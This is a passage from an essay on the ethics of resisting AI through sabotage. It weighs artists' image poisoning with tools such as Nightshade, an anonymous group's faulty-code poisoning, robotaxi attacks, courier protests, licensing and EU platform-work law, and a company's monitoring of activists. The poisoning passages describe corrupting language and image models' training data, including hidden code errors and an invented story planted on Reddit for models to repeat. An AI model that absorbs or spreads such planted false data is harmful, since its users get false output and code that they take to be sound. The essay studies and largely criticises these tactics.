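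Artists and authors can sue AI companies, but the courts are slow and the results have been mixed. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) concludes that the law is not moving fast enough for artists, some of whom see poisoning as their only protection. Karla Ortiz, Kelly McKernan and another artist sued several image-generator companies in January 2023, but a judge did not let their main copyright claims proceed until August 2024. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, over pirated copies, although the judge in that case thought that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

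Opponents of robotaxis had a legal remedy, because California's regulators heard their objections before ruling against them, though San Franciscans could fairly complain that the state made the decision for them. Couriers have the strongest claim that the law leaves them without a remedy, and #DeclineNow is the mildest of these tactics.

### Must a saboteur own up?

The American political philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies. People who engage in it accept the legal consequences, which shows the majority that they are sincere and still respect the law as a whole. Rawls thought it justified against clear and substantial injustice, normally after ordinary appeals had failed.

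The occupation of Microsoft's building site in Amsterdam comes closest to this, at least for those who climbed a crane and waited for the police. Poison Fountain's anonymous operators and people who burn a car and run fall far short of it. Declining an order breaks no law, so it needs no such defence.

Rawls's critics think his conditions exclude too much. Kimberley Brownlee argues in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) that people may have to keep a protest secret beforehand for it to work, and can still explain themselves afterwards. The historian Howard Zinn saw no reason why someone who breaks an unjust law should accept prison for it. Rawls was also writing about citizens who address their government in a nearly just society, whereas a courier's dispute is with a company, which has no duty to listen to its couriers' sense of justice.

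Candice Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She argues that the duties people usually cite for obeying the law, such as fairness and helping those in danger, can also require them to break it, and that covert, evasive or even violent resistance is sometimes justified. By her argument, poisoning data secretly is not unjustified just because it is secret. But Delmas still expects resisters to respect other people's basic interests, including their lives and physical safety. Poison Fountain's faulty code could threaten both if it ever reached a hospital.

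The political theorist William Scheuerman has replied that defenders of uncivil disobedience give up too easily on the public respect for law that makes protest persuasive. In practice, anonymous saboteurs can also stay wrong for years because they don't have to face people who disagree with them, as they would if they signed their names.

Secrecy can also be partial. An artist can announce on her website that some of her pictures will damage any model trained on them, without saying which. Developers then know the risk of copying her work, and she can defend her reasons in public, while the poisoned pictures remain effective.

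### Strikers and pipelines

The best defence of sabotage at work is an argument that the political theorist Alex Gourevitch makes for related strike tactics. In *The Right to Strike: A Radical View* (2018), he derives the right to strike from a right to resist oppression. Workers who are easy to replace usually can't win just by staying at home, as skilled workers often can, so he thinks they may use mass pickets and factory occupations, even where these violate property rights and the law. (American employers have been free to fire sit-down strikers since a Supreme Court ruling in 1939.) Hobsbawm's machine breakers were also easy to replace, as are couriers in a city with far too many of them.

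But occupying a factory stops the machines without ruining them. Someone who accepts Gourevitch's argument could extend it to false feedback, but would have to show that false feedback wins workers anything, and sabotage that managers never notice puts no pressure on them. Liberals who base the right to strike on freedom of contract object that the replacement worker may be poorer than the striker and has a claim to the job too. #DeclineNow avoids this problem because it only asks other couriers to join. The drivers who hung phones in trees took work from people no better off than themselves, so they can't claim to have been resisting oppression.

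Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar and climate activist, defends property damage more directly in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He argues that successful movements, from the suffragettes to the opponents of apartheid, had factions that destroyed property, and that later admirers leave these factions out of their accounts. Malm accepts that breaking things is a kind of violence but thinks it very different from hurting people. In 2007 his group let the air out of the tyres of large cars in rich parts of Stockholm and left leaflets explaining why.

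Burning a robotaxi in a crowded street fails even this standard, since the smoke can poison bystanders. Letting down the tyres of an empty, parked robotaxi might meet it. Malm would also ask whether the target was a luxury, which is debatable because some passengers are tourists and others are going home from a night shift.

Malm's critics doubt that damaging property helps a cause. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Malm replies that many of the supposedly peaceful campaigns included riots and sabotage. Most of the 323 campaigns also sought to bring down a government or win territory, so the figures are weak evidence about attacks on taxis. Experiments published in 2022 give Malm some support. They found that a radical group's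 tactics can make people more sympathetic to a moderate group with the same cause. But nobody has shown that the fires in Los Angeles won anything for the opponents of robotaxis.

Altered pictures have a similar problem. Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* points out that an artist who uses Nightshade alone won't meaningfully damage a large model. This is true even though the article's estimate that doing so takes millions of pictures is higher than Shan and colleagues' rule of thumb implies for a single concept. The artist may still reasonably take part if there is some chance that enough others will join her, just as people vote in elections that one vote won't decide.

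### Defending one's own work

Shawn Shan told Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, that Nightshade is a form of self-defence. He said that artists can't stop a big company from taking their data, but they can make sure that the data damages the model. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper on disguising a writer's style by swapping letters for look-alikes, says more bluntly, "If everyone wants your data, oblige them." It presents poisoning as a response to exploitation and violations of privacy, and denies recommending vigilantism.

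The argument has force. An artist has no duty to supply strangers with accurate training data, and she may alter her own picture however she likes. The alteration harms nobody unless someone copies the picture. If a developer complains that it spoiled a model, she can answer that the developer should have asked her permission before using it.

Self-defence, though, normally has to be necessary, proportionate and directed at the attacker. Glaze fits these conditions fairly well, because it interferes with the imitation of one artist's style and does little else. Nightshade fits less well, because the damage goes beyond whatever the developer took from the artist. It spoils the model's pictures of dogs for everybody, including people who want pictures based on someone else's licensed photographs. That is closer to deterrence, which is what Ben Zhao himself calls it.

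The English case *Bird v Holbrook* (1828) concerned a more dangerous deterrent. A man whose tulips had been stolen set a spring gun in his walled garden and put up no warning, because he wanted to catch the thief. The gun shot a youth who had climbed in after a stray peahen. The court ordered the owner to pay damages, and the lack of a warning counted heavily against him. A bad picture is far less serious than a gunshot wound, but the case shows that owning the property is not a complete defence for setting a hidden trap, and that such traps can harm people other than thieves.

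A notice on an artist's website can warn developers about poisoned images, but it won't reach the people who use their models. *Data Poisoning as Resistance* (Schoettner, 2026) notes that such attacks are often responses to earlier misuse. But the people who use a poisoned model did not misuse anything, and they did not consent to the attack.

A spoiled model hurts its developer mainly because customers dislike what it produces, so the tactic works by disappointing them. The harm to customers is therefore not quite collateral damage, as defenders might call it. Many moral philosophers think it is worse to harm people as a means than as a side effect.

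Strikes also put pressure on a company through its customers, and few people think that a rail strike wrongs every commuter. But a striker withholds work that she was never obliged to do, and commuters can see that the train isn't running, whereas people who use a poisoned model get false output that they take to be sound. This hardly matters with image generators, because someone who asks for a dog and gets a cat notices at once and tries again. People also have little right to good dog pictures made from photographs that the company used without permission.

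A grievance against an AI company, however just, can't justify poisoning code, because a hidden bug can lose the records of people who have never used AI and have taken nothing from anyone. A saboteur who chooses errors because they are hard to notice also chooses to leave those people no way of protecting themselves.

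## What developers, employers and governments can legitimately do

A company has a right to protect its software from sabotage, but its response is legitimate only if it protects people from harm, is proportionate to the act, does not punish lawful dissent, and leaves objectors a real way to be heard. They have that only if someone with the power to change the decision has to consider their objections and answer them.

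The Frame Breaking Act of 1812 fails this test. Parliament had rejected the knitters' petitions for decades, and then it made frame breaking punishable by death. Amazon did much better when drivers hung phones in trees to get routes before others could. It changed how it assigned routes, which removed the advantage without penalising drivers who hadn't taken part.

The conditions can conflict. A hospital that finds false data in its software should switch the software off before it hears grievances. But an emergency justifies only the measures needed to deal with it, so the hospital should still hear the grievances.

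### Notices to crawlers

Website owners usually refuse crawlers with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may visit and the pages they may copy. The convention dates from 1994, and the IETF made it a formal standard in 2022. The IETF warned that the file does not control access, so a crawler can ignore it.

Many owners have put up such notices. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that owners closed off at least 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text, in a single year. Most AI crawlers seem to comply, though compliance has got worse. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge crawlers, found that AI crawlers ignored a notice in about 3% of their requests in late 2024 and about 13% in spring 2025. TollBit profits if publishers are worried, which could bias its figures upward, but its count also misses crawlers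 that pose as ordinary browsers.

A crawler that follows robots.txt can still collect a picture whose artist has opted out, because the file covers a website rather than the picture itself. If a fan reposts a painting, the artist's robots.txt doesn't apply to the fan's site, which may have its own file or none. Artists who show their work on a portfolio site usually can't edit that site's file.

In the European Union, the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. For works posted online, the reservation should be machine-readable. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and obeying these reservations. The European Commission was due to gain the power in August 2026 to fine model makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever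 is higher.

Much depends on the form of the notice. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his photographs from a picture agency whose terms, written in plain English, forbade automated copying. He lost in Hamburg in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. The appeal judges were not persuaded that software could have read such a notice when LAION copied the picture in 2021.

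An opt-out that developers obey meets the test reasonably well, although it puts the work on the artist, who has to know about the file and control the website. Requiring permission first would be fairer to her. Radio stations get permission to play songs by paying a collecting society, which negotiates for its songwriters. A similar arrangement for pictures could spare developers from asking 5 billion pictures' owners one at a time, which they rightly say nobody could do.

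Developers may also filter out poisoned material, since that protects their users. Discarding a poisoned picture respects the artist's refusal to have it used for training. But a developer that cleans the picture and trains on it anyway overrides that refusal, and has no standing to complain that she poisoned it.

### Paying for data

Licensing deals often pay whoever owns the website instead of the people who made the material. Stack Overflow's users deleted their answers after the site made a deal with OpenAI without asking them. HarperCollins handled this better in 2024, when it arranged to license some non-fiction books to a technology company for $5,000 a title over three years. Authors were offered half the money and could refuse, which some did.

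The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* paid authors for pirated books they had not agreed to let the company use. The payment was for how Anthropic had obtained its copies, not for training on them, which the judge had ruled lawful, as SFist reported. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated files, but the settlement covered only about 480,000 works because many files were duplicates and many other books lacked the required US copyright registration. Anthropic agreed to destroy the files but did not have to retrain any model.

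Payment on that scale would mean little to most artists. If a developer paid $1.5 billion for the 5 billion pictures in LAION's collection, the price would be

$1.5 billion ÷ 5 billion = $0.30 per picture

Kelly McKernan, who has just over 50 paintings in the collection, would get about $15. An artist who lives on commissions would gain much more from being able to refuse, or from being paid more for the right to imitate her in particular.

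Nobody has measured whether payment or consent reduces poisoning. That would require comparing how much false material people post before and after a deal, and neither the saboteurs nor the developers publish such figures. In one discouraging example, Reddit users invented a story that Vance had rabies for AI models to repeat, even though Google has reportedly paid Reddit about $60 million a year since 2024 for access to its posts. But the money went to Reddit, so the example is weak evidence of what would happen if the users themselves had a contract. Permission and payment would probably satisfy some artists, but not Poison Fountain's operators.

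### Europe's law on managing by app

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 to give them some of the rights that drivers elsewhere have tried to get by trickery. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists a right to information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions, and a way to contest them.

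Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a platform must tell workers the main factors its software uses and how much each one counts. A person, not a program, must make any decision to suspend or close an account. A worker who asks for a review is entitled to a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls a courier, the law presumes that he is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Parekh and Bell call this a rebuttable presumption of employment in *EU Platform Work Directive*.

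These rules would help with several of the drivers' complaints. If they applied in Jakarta, Gojek could not automatically freeze an account over a parcel left at the wrong door. Couriers would not have to refuse orders for an evening to learn what makes the price rise. The directive does not make the price fair, however, because a platform can explain why an order pays $3 without raising the amount.

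The drivers who hung phones in trees worked out Amazon's rule without any disclosure, and secrecy gave an intermediary something to sell. That weakens any objection from platforms that openness helps people cheat. If a rule fails as soon as drivers know it, the company probably needs a better rule, as Amazon's quick repair suggests.

Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that 23 of the 27 member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having implemented the directive. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, based on Haász's (2026) report on the Hungarian news site 444, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. France was still drafting its law.

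Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, had to ask the government for a draft only weeks beforehand. It also suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a ban on subcontracted labour in food delivery. A subcontracted courier takes orders from the platform's app, but the small firm that holds his contract is responsible for his rights, rather than the platform.

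The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so a courier generally can't enforce it against a private company until his country passes a law. The count of four slightly exaggerates the failure, since Spain, for example, has presumed since 2021 that delivery riders are employees, and it gives their representatives information about the algorithms. But unions told Stawiska's outlet, EUobserver, that some governments plan to use the new law to weaken existing protections. A government that leaves couriers waiting for a promised remedy will find it harder to tell them they should have used lawful means.

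### Agreements before the software arrives

Korean metalworkers have won stronger rights than the directive offers. On 27 November 2026 their union and the industry's employers signed an agreement on AI in production and personnel management. According to Lee's article in Insight, an employer must notify the union before introducing AI. If the union asks, the two sides jointly examine the likely effects on jobs and working conditions. The employer may then go ahead only after they agree on measures for employment, training, safety and personal data.

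This comes close to a veto, and employers elsewhere would object that it lets a union block useful machinery indefinitely, which it could. The employers signed it anyway, perhaps because they preferred introducing the machinery slowly to introducing it amid resentment. The agreement is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents sabotage, and it covers an industry with a strong union. Lee also describes a survey of 1,078 workers in Korea's video game industry, in which 80.3% said AI made them more efficient and 77.3% felt less secure in their jobs because of it. Only 26.7% said their employer was holding formal talks with staff about it.

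Hollywood's unions negotiated over AI after the strikes of 2023. Under the Writers Guild's 2023 contract, a studio could not make a writer use AI, had to tell writers when material it gave them was AI-generated, and could not treat such material as a writer's work when deciding credit. The actors' contract required consent and payment before a studio made a digital replica of a performer. Both contracts were due to expire in the first half of 2026, so they are best read as examples of what a union can get when its members are hard to replace. Workers who are easier to replace, such as insurance clerks, have less bargaining power.

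The writers' right to refuse AI is especially useful for preventing sabotage, because an employee who can openly decline a tool has less reason to pretend to use it.

### Streets and building sites

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. The state had already passed a law to deal with this, which took effect in July 2026. Officers can now send the company a notice of noncompliance, which goes on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice itself carries no fine, but the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit. Emergency officials can also order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area, and the company has two minutes to redirect its fleet.

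Waymo's cars jammed San Francisco's streets on 4 July, when the new rules were three days old. An order to leave an area does little when a car is already stuck, so Mayor Lurie asked the state for a different approach. In a letter described by Barmann, he wrote that companies should "prove it before you deploy it", but he did not seek to ban the cars from major events. Waymo had already had trouble that year with flooded roads in San Antonio and with construction zones, which led it to suspend its freeway service in May. Even after millions of miles of ordinary driving, its software was evidently not ready for every unusual condition.

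Lurie's demand passes the test, since it protects the public and burdens only the company. To be enforceable, it needs a numerical limit. The state might require, for example, that in a staged power cut no car in a group of 50 blocks a lane for more than five minutes. The mayor had to write a letter because the state, not the city, licenses robotaxis in California. A state senator withdrew a bill in 2024 that would have given cities more say. Under local control, a driver crossing the Bay Area would face dozens of sets of rules, but a city that has to live with the cars should at least be able to require data about where they stop.

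Communities have more power over data centres because a company needs land and a grid connection. In 2022 the Dutch government restricted the largest ones, those covering more than 10 hectares with a connection of at least 70 megawatts. A fixed threshold gives companies a reason to build just under it, the sort of loophole Extinction Rebellion complained about in Amsterdam. Some American local officials have signed non-disclosure agreements with developers, so residents learned late which company was coming and how much power or water the site would use. A public meeting is a real hearing only if the council has not yet decided and could still refuse the project, and residents will quickly notice if it can't.

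### Firing people who refuse

The executives in Writer's survey who planned to lay off people who can't or won't use AI should treat the two groups differently. Workers who can't use a tool need training, and dismissing them protects nobody. Those who refuse may be lazy, or they may have noticed a fault in the tool, such as inventing policy numbers.

An employer can normally decide how staff do their work, so dismissing someone for refusing to use a tool that works is not always wrong, but it is hard to justify before anyone has asked her why. An employer has good grounds to dismiss an employee if it can prove she secretly entered false corrections, because these could harm customers. Employers who punish open refusal as severely as secret sabotage give those who refuse a reason to switch to sabotage, which is less likely to be caught.

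### Anthropic and the activists

In September 2026 Daniel Boguslaw wrote in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. His evidence was a job posting and an interview with Anthropic's security managers. The posting was for someone to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", and it listed activism among them, alongside terrorism and crime. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

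In its posting for a related job, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead*, Anthropic describes its security team as "responsible for protecting our people, facilities, and operations worldwide". It also lists activism as a threat there and seeks someone who will foster "ethical judgment" among the analysts. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to catch escalation early, and the newspaper found that the company was already following several of the people it later reported to police.

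Anthropic has reason to be worried about the man who entered its lobby on 15 April, five days after the firebomb at Sam Altman's home, and any company would want to know more about him. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* reports that he followed an employee in, carrying an envelope with a top executive's name on it, and told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone.

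The magazine's most quoted example is weaker than it looks. Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, said in the interview that samdesk, a firm that detects risks for its clients, had given an hour's notice that a protest would start early. Anthropic then took a visiting executive into a hotel by the service entrance. Ellison does not mention in the quoted passage what the protest was about, so it may have had nothing to do with AI. Nobody stopped the protest or punished anyone for attending. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) quotes a post in which the journalist Brian Merchant joked that you know you are doing good when you need surveillance to avoid the public. The jibe is fair, but it is legitimate for an executive to use a side door to avoid a protest.

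"Pre-crime" is the magazine's term and not Anthropic's, though one of the security managers did speak of becoming "proactive and predictive". Prediction is where the serious objection lies. Suppose a company watches 10,000 critics, ten of whom would ever attack anyone, and its system catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging only 1% of the rest:

0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100 harmless people flagged

9 ÷ (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

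Even if a system were far more accurate than any likely to exist, more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would be harmless.

Anthropic reported a man to the San Francisco police because he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Police did not arrest him, and he later said he had been joking. Reporting such a message is defensible, but the company refused to show police the messages, citing its own policy. Withholding messages protects users' privacy in general, but it left this user without a transcript to check the company's accusation against. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic, since it could be liable if it kept quiet and someone died. He also expected AI companies to report more people who pose no danger as public hatred of the companies grows.

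The team's stated purpose also needs narrowing. Anthropic's *Protective Intelligence Specialist* posting says the team manages physical risks to protect the company's "people, assets, operations, and reputation", but peaceful critics can damage a reputation without posing any physical risk. The team can legitimately watch for threats, weapons and attempted break-ins, but not keep files on people because they organise lawful protests. Even if no one ever acts on those files, people who expect to have one kept on them will stay at home.

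Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing what conduct puts someone on its list, how long it keeps the record, and how a person can challenge it. The Platform Work Directive sets a useful precedent by barring platforms from processing workers' personal data to predict whether they will exercise basic rights such as joining a union.

### What reduces sabotage?

The evidence on this is poor. Gartner reports that employees use AI up to 24% more when they understand their future role and are confident that their work has value. It recommends telling people how their jobs will change, training them for their own job, and letting them help set the standards for judging their work. The advice is sensible, but the figure barely supports it. "Up to" means that 24% is the best result rather than the typical one. If 50 out of 100 employees used AI before, 24% more would be 62. People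 who are good with AI may also feel surer of their future because of that skill, in which case reassuring the others would change little. Most importantly, Gartner measured use, and someone can use a tool every day while sabotaging it with bad input.

The suggestions collected by IT Pro come from consultants and software firms and are untested. The most useful is from Charles Radclyffe, the founder of an AI company, who advises employers to treat resistance as a sign that either the technology or the incentives are wrong. One cybersecurity researcher suggests rewarding staff, with cash if necessary, for reporting bias, errors and leaks. Lee adds that 69% of executives in Writer's survey said their company was cutting jobs because of AI, and no wording seems likely to reassure the staff of those companies.

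Better evidence comes from the Swing riots of 1830. Caprettini and Voth found that threshing machines had a much weaker link to unrest where labourers could find other work nearby. The study can't prove that having other job options would reduce unrest among insurance workers today. Still, it suggests that severance pay, retraining and help finding another job, which address the job loss itself, would do more than better presentations about the future of work.

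### Does giving way reward sabotage?

Many managers will object that concessions teach people to break things, and there is some historical evidence for this. Kent magistrates encouraged others to break threshing machines by punishing the first offenders lightly. Waymo preferred to avoid one Chandler neighbourhood rather than prosecute a man there, which could have encouraged his neighbours in the same way.

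The objection is right about leniency towards dangerous acts. It is less convincing about grievances. Suppose a concession is worth G to a worker, who has a chance pₛ of winning it by sabotage and pₗ by lawful complaint, at a cost of cₛ or cₗ. Sabotage is the better bet when

(pₛ − pₗ) × G > cₛ − cₗ

Suppose a worker wants a raise worth $1,000. Sabotage has a 30% chance of winning it and a petition has a 5% chance, but the risk of punishment makes sabotage $200 more costly. The higher chance of success is worth $250, so sabotage is the better choice. If the employer starts to grant reasonable petitions and their chance rises to 15%, that advantage falls to $150 and the petition becomes the better choice, with no increase in punishment. Real people are angrier and less exact than this, and the calculation is irrelevant to someone who wants the technology gone. Stopping that person depends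 on security and the criminal law.

In Pouget's story of the Paris telegraph operators, the administration made the mistake of ignoring their petition for a raise until the lines stopped working. Refusing the raise afterwards would have punished every operator for what a few had done, and left the pay as bad as before. A company in that position can still prosecute whoever cut the lines, if it can find them, and settle the pay claim with the people who signed the petition.
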